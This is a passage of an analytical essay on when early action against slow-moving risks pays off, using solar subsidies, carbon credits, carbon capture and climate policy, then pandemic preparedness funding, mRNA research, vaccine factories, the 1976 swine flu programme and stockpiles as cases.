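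Their division still depends on a judgement about how much private research would have happened without a subsidised market. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found a cleaner test in American production during the Second World War, when the military bought weapons because it was at war, not because they had become cheap. Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing production experience and half to progress that would have come with time.

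If solar followed the same pattern, half of the 13-fold fall in price between 2000 and 2019, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have happened without any new production. Without that production, modules would have cost about $1.40 per watt in 2019, roughly what buyers paid in 2011. On this estimate, production brought the 2019 price forward by years, but subsidies were responsible for only part of that, since companies would have built some panels anyway. The estimate is rough, because the pattern for weapons may not hold for solar panels.

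Even eight years is valuable when every tonne of emissions adds to the danger. But German electricity customers paid heavily for it. In 2012 economists at the RWI research institute put the cost of payments already promised at more than €100 billion. Germany got fairly little electricity for that money, and may have cut European emissions by less than its solar output suggests. The EU had capped total emissions from power stations, so when German stations burned less coal, other companies could buy the spare permits. The programme would have looked like a poor way to cut emissions in an evaluation limited to Germany in those years. Most of the benefit came later, in countries that bought cheap panels.

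### Policies that cut emissions and policies that didn't

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, made the broadest attempt so far to find out which policies worked. They studied about 1,500 policies in 41 countries from 1998 to 2022. They used a computer to search each part of each country's economy for sudden drops in emissions that economic and population trends couldn't explain, then checked which policies had started at about the same time.

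The team found 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even the higher figure is only about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. Many of the successes combined several policies. In Britain, for example, electricity emissions fell sharply after the government combined a minimum carbon price with renewable subsidies and a plan to close coal power stations. INET Oxford's *Our Climate Policy Explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded* notes that the team found no such drop in any other British sector.

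The other 1,400 or so policies weren't necessarily wasted. Michael Grubb, an energy economist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, says the method misses thousands of smaller measures, many of which reinforce one another. The method also compares countries with each other, so if German subsidies make solar panels cheaper in every country, emissions fall in the comparison countries too and the benefit goes undetected. A carbon price that did nothing alone might also have become effective once people had a clean alternative to buy. OECD's *What works* (2025) reports that carbon pricing didn't consistently cut electricity emissions in developing countries, partly because the prices were too low, so the problem may be how the policy was designed rather than carbon pricing itself.

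Carbon credits provide clearer evidence of waste. A company that earns a credit is supposed to have prevented a tonne of emissions, and it can sell that credit to someone who wants to offset their own. Probst and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. The projects had issued credits for almost a billion tonnes, but less than 16% of those credits represented real cuts.

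| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real cuts |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, another industrial gas | 16% |
| More efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No clear effect |
| Forest management in the United States | No clear effect |

Chinese companies would probably have built the wind farms without the money from carbon credits. A credit from such a project leads to higher emissions if its buyer would otherwise have cut their own. The studies cover about a fifth of all credits issued, and the rest may be better or worse. They also don't count slow effects. Money from credits might have helped Chinese turbine makers grow and cut their prices, although each buyer had paid only for a tonne of emissions cuts.

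Carbon capture shows what can happen when a government funds a technology that has too few customers. The technology is meant to trap carbon dioxide from a power station or factory and store it underground. In *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 11 demonstration projects on which the Department of Energy had spent about $1.1 billion since 2009.

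| Projects | Number | Federal spending | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power stations | 8 | $684 million | 1 |
| Factories and other industrial sites | 3 | $438 million | 2 |

The department spent $472 million on four coal projects that were never built, almost $300 million more than it had planned to risk on their early stages. According to the GAO, senior officials had told staff to keep supporting projects that missed their milestones. That spending counts as waste because the missed milestones were evidence of trouble at the time.

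The one completed coal project, Petra Nova in Texas, sold its carbon dioxide to an oil field to help extract more oil. It stopped capturing carbon in 2020, after oil prices fell, and restarted in 2023. The GAO's review came between those dates, so it covers the shutdown but not the restart. An audit of completed plants also includes little of what engineers learn from a failure. Congress had never set a national carbon price, which would have given power companies a reason to pay for capture. The projects might have done better with one, just as the British subsidies worked alongside a minimum carbon price.

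### Warming and policy in late 2026

Projected warming for 2100 has fallen since 2015, when it was between 3°C and 3.5°C, according to UNEP figures cited in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. In October 2026, UNEP projected 2.8°C under current policies. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, put the figure at 2.7°C that November in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

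The tracker's warming projections fell by about a degree in the five years after the Paris Agreement and have barely moved since, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*. Some of the apparent changes in projections come from new methods. UNEP's projection for current policies dropped from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to changes in the calculation.

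The present course is still dangerous. Countries emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about as much as in 2024. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid warming well past 1.5°C. To return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, but their current pledges would cut them by only 11% to 15%. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) compares that amount to eight years of emissions.

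Delay has also made the necessary emissions cuts steeper, as Vogt-Schilb and colleagues would expect. Climate Action Tracker estimates that emissions must now fall by about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year after that to minimize the overshoot.

Some governments have reversed their policies. The largest reversals are in the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement again and cut back its tax credits for wind and solar power. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its vehicle emissions limits. In October an appeals court refused to suspend that decision while a legal challenge continues (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). According to *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (Último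 Segundo, 2026), these reversals add about 1.5 billion tonnes to projected global emissions in 2035. That is within the range Stechemesser and colleagues gave for the combined emissions cuts from the 63 successes they identified.

The American rules for power stations have been especially unstable. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) describes a decade of rewriting:

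- In 2015 the Obama administration issued a plan to shift electricity generation to cleaner sources.
- In 2019 the first Trump administration replaced it with a narrower rule, which an appeals court struck down in 2021.
- In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the approach behind the 2015 plan.
- In 2024 the Biden administration issued standards that relied on carbon capture and on burning gas alongside coal.
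- In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of those standards and proposed to repeal the rest.

None of these rules forced an existing power station to cut its emissions. The 2015 plan never took effect, but emissions from American power stations still reached its 2030 target by about 2019, because gas and renewable power had become cheaper. Someone who saw only the target and the result would have wrongly credited the plan for the reduction.

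The failures in carbon capture also made the 2024 standards easier to attack. According to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026), the EPA argued that nobody had adequately shown that a power station could capture 90% of its carbon dioxide. The agency wanted to repeal the standards anyway, so its argument isn't a neutral judgement, but a few more working plants would have made that argument harder to defend.

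Climate Action Tracker names Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as countries that have retreated, and Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025. The UN climate talks in Turkey closed in November 2026 without agreement on a planned "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). But solar power kept growing, and repealing a tax credit in one country doesn't remove other countries' ability to build cheap panels. Clean sources met all the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, and India and China were building renewable power at a record pace.

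### Why early action worked for solar power

Engineers and governments wanted cheap solar power and could measure their progress. They knew what a panel cost per watt and how much electricity it produced, so governments could lower subsidies as prices fell. Buyers of carbon credits couldn't check whether a project had cut emissions, because that depended on what would have happened without it. As a result, many paid for cuts that never happened.

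Solar manufacturers also got feedback quickly and often. They made millions of small, nearly identical panels, so they could test a change on one production line and copy it if it worked. By contrast, a carbon capture plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes years to build. Eight coal projects were too few to learn much from, especially when only one was completed. Like solar manufacturers, the countries that limited CFCs got regular feedback through their reviews.

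Solar panels were also useful long before they could make any difference to the climate. They powered satellites, then calculators, then houses, and each group of customers paid for some of the improvements that the next one needed. These sales gave companies money for research and a reason to continue when governments lost interest. Someone who wants cheaper electricity may buy a solar panel without caring about climate change, whereas captured carbon dioxide has few buyers apart from oil companies.

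## What pandemic preparedness shows about acting early

Unlike solar panels, idle vaccine factories and mask stockpiles have few customers between pandemics, so someone has to keep paying for them. Governments have often failed to do so.

### Panic and neglect

Jim Yong Kim, a former president of the World Bank, described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. In the United States, for example, Congress approved about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006, when bird flu was spreading soon after SARS, then $7.7 billion during the 2009 flu pandemic and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. But the yearly grants that pay for permanent staff and planning shrank over the same period. The table gives rounded figures from Trust for America's Health, a public health group.

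| Year | Grants to state and local health departments | Grants to hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, the year of SARS | $939 million | $515 million |
| 2014, the year of the Ebola emergency | $656 million | $255 million |
| 2020, set before COVID-19 | $675 million | $276 million |
| 2023 | $735 million | $305 million |

The 2003 grants were large mainly because of the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, not because of SARS. Over the next twenty years, prices rose by about two-thirds, and the grants fell in real terms by more than half for health departments and nearly two-thirds for hospitals. COVID-19 raised both grants by only about a tenth.

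Governments can also divert emergency money before spending it. In April 2016 the White House moved $510 million from Ebola to Zika because Congress hadn't yet funded a Zika response.

Interest in SARS faded too. By 2016 Peter Hotez and his colleagues in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials but couldn't find anyone to pay for them. The trials might have produced useful safety data before a related virus appeared in late 2019. The earlier work still helped, because the team used similar methods to make Corbevax, a cheap COVID-19 vaccine that India authorised in December 2021.

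In September 2021, after COVID-19 had killed more than 600,000 Americans, the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress provided very little of it.

### Why voters reward relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for a political cause of such neglect. They compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood defences.

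Counties differ in many ways, so Healy and Malhotra mainly compared each county with itself in other elections. They also controlled for national swings, disaster damage and the governing party's previous vote share. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county. On average, $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

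Voters rewarded only direct relief payments to individuals, not government spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. Short memories don't seem to explain the result. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them in one term.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced property and crop damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million:

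$49.4 million / $6.7 million = about $7.37 per dollar.

Flood defences last longer than one cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the defences lose about 6% of their value each year and that money could earn 4% elsewhere. On those assumptions, the first cycle's benefit is worth about $5 today, the next about $3.40, and so on, for a total of about $15 per dollar spent.

The standard error of the $15 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average for the projects that governments chose, and the best project they passed over might be worth less. But the estimate leaves out any lives saved. It covers floods, storms and fires, which are frequent enough for people to compare damage with and without defences, so it isn't a reliable estimate for pandemic preparedness.

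The political finding is more likely to carry over, because voters can't see a pandemic that preparation prevented. Even a disaster they have lived through may not hold their attention for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The questions weren't identical, but that probably doesn't explain so large a drop. After an earlier storm, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government planned to finish new defences for the city by 1978, but they were still incomplete when Katrina arrived.

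Other research suggests that voters aren't hostile to preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports another study, which found that people opposed it because they knew little about its advantages, not because they had never been through a disaster. People may tell researchers they support preparedness but not notice when a government pays for it.

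Politicians might gain from disaster preparedness if they made it more visible. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and residents. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, though the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme on the day of a 2001 earthquake near Seattle, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

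### What scientists already had in 2020

COVID-19 vaccines are the strongest evidence that work done before a pandemic can be worthwhile. In a 2023 BMJ study, Lalani and colleagues found that the US government had spent at least $31.9 billion on the mRNA vaccines by March 2022. It spent only $337 million of that, about 1%, before the pandemic. After the pandemic began, it spent $29.2 billion on buying the vaccines, $2.2 billion on clinical trials and $108 million on manufacturing and basic research.

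The early research mattered because much of it had to happen in sequence. *How Did We Get Here*, a review of vaccine history, traces this research from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to the first mRNA vaccines, which French scientists made in 1993. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of mRNA's building blocks made it much less likely to provoke a harmful immune reaction. Scientists studying MERS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in 2012, later learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine.

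Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days, and a volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. Nobody could have made that vaccine before the virus appeared, so Hanson's advice to wait was right for the last step, but only because other people had already done the earlier steps.

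Money alone couldn't have replaced years of experience with mRNA in 2020. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine as quickly. Moderna and BioNTech had spent years on the technology and had already tested it against other diseases. But experience didn't guarantee success for CureVac, a German company founded in 2000 to work on mRNA, which abandoned its first COVID-19 vaccine after a trial found it only about 48% effective.

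*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites an estimate that having capacity for another 1.5 billion vaccine courses a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion, or about $14 billion a day. At that rate, the $337 million would have paid for itself if it had brought the vaccines forward by 34 minutes.

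That comparison makes early research look better than it should because it starts with a success. Lalani and colleagues didn't count private or foreign funding, or all the research on vaccines that never worked. But even if the full cost were a thousand times higher, saving 24 days would have covered it.

Much of this research was capacity building, since scientists could use mRNA against many diseases. The MERS research was closer to direct work because it targeted one family of viruses, which turned out to include the virus that caused the next pandemic.

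### Building vaccine factories in advance

After regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines, the main delay was making enough of them. Manufacturers took about two years from the discovery of the virus to produce enough to vaccinate 70% of the world. Glennerster and colleagues calculated whether it would be worth building more factories before the next pandemic.

They needed to know how often pandemics come, but the largest are too rare to count directly. They therefore used a list of 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 had usable records of deaths and duration. The long record gave them the relative chances of small and large epidemics. The last 20 years of data gave them the present rate, with an epidemic large enough to detect in seven of those years. Their fitted curve implies about a 2.7% chance, in a year with one epidemic, that it is at least as deadly as COVID-19. So the yearly chance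 of such a pandemic is

7/20 × 2.7% = about 0.95%,

or once in about 105 years. That is about a 9% chance per decade.

They then estimated the damage at each level of severity, counting deaths, lost economic output and lost schooling. Averaged over all future years, pandemics cost the world $712 billion a year, and deaths make up 73% of this total. The table shows how the total changes with the main assumptions.

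| Assumption changed | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|
| None | $712 billion |
| Half the chance of a pandemic | $356 billion |
| Twice the chance | $1,165 billion |
| No upper limit on severity short of extinction | $1,486 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 4% | $2,136 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% | $582 billion |

The upper limit matters most for catastrophic risk. In the main estimate, no pandemic can be worse than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu, which is 100 million deaths. Without that limit, the average loss more than doubles because the worst pandemics, though unlikely, would kill so many people. Data since 1600 also can't show how likely people are to release a pathogen designed to be deadlier than natural ones.

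The proposed programme would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that. It would let manufacturers produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world within six months. Its expected net gain over waiting for the next pandemic is more than $500 billion. The comparison is fair to the option of waiting, because it assumes that factories would still be built as fast as possible once a pandemic started, even before regulators approved a vaccine.

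A rough check suggests the conclusion doesn't depend on precise forecasts. At a 4% discount rate, $5 billion a year forever is worth $125 billion today, so the programme costs at most about $185 billion. If the benefits were only half as large, they would still exceed its cost by more than $150 billion.

Companies won't build this capacity on their own because they would receive only a small part of its value. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to make one course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Governments are also tempted to let others pay, since one country's factories leave more vaccine for everyone else. But the United States would gain about $61 billion even if it acted alone.

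The factories would also have to work when people needed them. The American government had paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep capacity in reserve, but contamination at its plant ruined doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in 2021. Glennerster and colleagues suggest letting reserve factories make ordinary vaccines between pandemics. That would bring in some income, as early sales did for solar manufacturers, and give the staff regular practice.

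### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

The best-known example of apparent waste began at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In early 1976 a flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one from 1918 infected more than 200 soldiers there and killed one. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress approved $135 million for it. Vaccinations began on 1 October. Officials suspended them in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. No pandemic came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

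Making the vaccine was sensible insurance. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, reported that experts had put the chance of a pandemic at about 2% to 20%. If the chance was 2%, and the pandemic would have killed about 70,000 Americans, as the one in 1957 did, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved 700 lives on average. At $135 million, that is about $190,000 per life, or roughly $1 million in today's money. American governments routinely spend more than that to prevent a death.

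Vaccinating people straight away was a separate and worse decision than producing the vaccine. By October the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without a swine flu epidemic. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding on production and vaccination together in March, without setting a point at which to reconsider. The government could have stored the vaccine until someone found the virus spreading again. Waiting would have carried some risk, because flu can spread faster than doctors can vaccinate people, but it would have preserved most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm. The vaccine was insurance that went unused, but much of the vaccination campaign was waste on the evidence available that autumn, even before anyone knew about the risk of paralysis.

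### Flu drugs and expired masks

Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu, a flu drug, between 2006 and 2013. In 2014 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours. It found no good evidence that Tamiflu kept people out of hospital or prevented serious complications, and the drug increased nausea and vomiting. Many newspapers concluded that governments had wasted their money.

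The trials had mostly tested the drug on otherwise healthy people with ordinary flu, so there were too few deaths to show whether it saved lives. In another study that year, Muthuri and colleagues looked at about 29,000 hospital patients from the 2009 pandemic and found a 19% lower risk of death among those who had received Tamiflu or a similar drug. But doctors hadn't chosen at random which patients to treat, and patients who died quickly had less time to receive treatment, which can make a drug look better than it is. Roche, which makes Tamiflu, also funded the study.

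Some stockpiling of Tamiflu was reasonable, because in a deadly pandemic without a vaccine even a weak drug could save thousands of lives. But governments bought enough for a large share of their populations without insisting on the full trial reports, which Roche didn't give Cochrane until 2013. They could have asked for better evidence before paying, so the part of the purchase that this evidence would have ruled out was waste. Britain also wasted £74 million of Tamiflu, which it wrote off because health service organisations hadn't kept proper records of how they stored it.

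Supplies that expire unused are a normal cost of insurance, but a government that doesn't replace them can waste everything it spent before. The United States gave out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and mostly didn't replace them. In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators, masks and other supplies. In 2011, short of money, it ended the programme to save at most $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of what it had spent. By 2020 the mobile hospitals were gone and millions of the masks had expired.

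### Preparing for the last attack

American biodefence spending has followed the attacks that people remember. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Three years later, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for medicines and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and a few other known threats. A 2021 New York Times investigation found that the anthrax vaccine made by Emergent BioSolutions had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's yearly budget of about $500 million for most of the previous decade.

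Officials had some good reasons to buy anthrax vaccine. An attacker might choose anthrax because a country had no defence against it, and companies that make the vaccine have few other customers. But anthrax doesn't spread easily from person to person, and early treatment with antibiotics usually works. The missing masks would have helped against almost any respiratory disease, including one that nobody had predicted.

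A modest stock of anthrax vaccine was therefore insurance that went unused, but spending so much of the budget on it probably can't be defended that way, because officials knew after 2009 that they hadn't replaced the masks. As in the earlier example of a funder facing two dangers, dividing a budget badly can waste much of its value even when every purchase has some use.

### Can anyone measure preparedness?

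Preparedness is harder to defend because governments can't show that it works. In October 2019, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and two partner organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second, but both then suffered very high numbers of COVID-19 deaths. Several early studies found that the scores didn't predict how well countries did in the pandemic, and in some of these studies countries with higher scores did worse.

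Those comparisons had two large flaws. Countries with high scores tend to be rich and have many old people, whom COVID-19 was far more likely to kill. These countries also counted deaths more completely. To see how much this matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that COVID-19 kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Better-prepared country | Less-prepared country |
|---|---|---|
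| Population over 65 | 20% | 5% |
| Infected | 15% | 30% |
| Deaths per million people | 1,620 | 1,035 |
| Deaths that officials record | All | One in four |
| Recorded deaths per million people | 1,620 | 259 |

The better-prepared country has half the infection rate, yet it records more than six times as many deaths per person.

In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems by adjusting for age and estimating how many more people than usual had died in each of 183 countries, a measure that includes deaths officials missed. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower death rates on average, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

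However, a 2022 study in the Lancet that also adjusted for age and missed infections and deaths found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. It found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another. The two studies measured different outcomes and used different controls. For example, the Lancet study adjusted for national income in its analysis of death rates. Since rich countries usually score higher on preparedness, this could hide part of any effect of preparedness, but it could also remove an advantage that came from wealth.

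The index probably measures something useful on average, but it is a poor guide to any single country. It mostly recorded what countries had, such as laboratories and written plans. It couldn't predict whether leaders would follow those plans or whether the public would do what leaders asked.

Small outbreaks offer a better test of preparedness because they happen every year. In 2021 public health experts proposed the "7-1-7" target, under which a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more day and complete its first response within another seven. When researchers applied the target to 41 outbreaks in five countries, only 27% met all three deadlines. Timing each step shows officials which delays to fix, though quick action against a small outbreak doesn't prove that a country could cope with a pandemic.

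### Agreements and money in late 2026

Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex is supposed to settle what countries receive in return for quickly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

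Countries would share pathogen sequences in exchange for access to vaccines, medicines and tests. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the relevant products as they made them, and would donate at least half of that share. But Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that richer countries wanted to let people use the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries would then find it hard to claim a share of the products, because they couldn't show who had used their data.

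Bargaining before a crisis is easier when nobody knows who will need help, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a US-China deal on AI. With pandemics, countries already know roughly who will make most of the vaccines and who will have to wait for them, so early talks haven't removed the conflict between the two groups.

Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 and failed to finish at a two-week meeting in November. As that meeting began, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that France's Anne-Claire Amprou was joining the leadership. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). More rounds will start in January, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article critical of the agreement in Rebel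 News, a partisan Canadian outlet.

People disagree about how much the delay matters. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for an advocacy group that focuses on developing countries, Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote that some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. WHO's director-general told negotiators that their real deadline was the next pandemic. Both have a point. A bad rule could last for decades, but the Pandemic Agreement can't take effect until negotiators finish the annex and 60 countries then ratify it. The Montreal Protocol's modest first limits, by contrast, took effect while countries negotiated stronger ones. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so the agreement probably won't cover one of the largest makers and buyers of vaccines.

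The United States has also cut its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled $766 million in awards to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic flu. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Together, the awards and projects were worth more than three times what Lalani and colleagues found the government had spent on mRNA before COVID-19.

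Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and said his department would support other kinds of vaccine. Protection against COVID-19 infection did fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasted longer. Supporting several technologies also makes sense, because nobody knows which will work against the next virus. Glennerster and colleagues put only a third of their planned capacity into mRNA. But mRNA vaccines are the easiest to redesign for a new virus and may be the quickest to produce in large amounts, so a country that gives them up loses time in the first months of a pandemic.

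In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international group that pays for vaccine development, offered up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. The funding keeps one vaccine in development but replaces only a small part of the cancelled money.

Money for general preparedness is also short. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from outside donors. The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up that year to help fill the gap, initially raised about $2 billion, enough to cover it for roughly ten weeks. In its 2026 budget proposal, the White House asked Congress to end the hospital preparedness grants.
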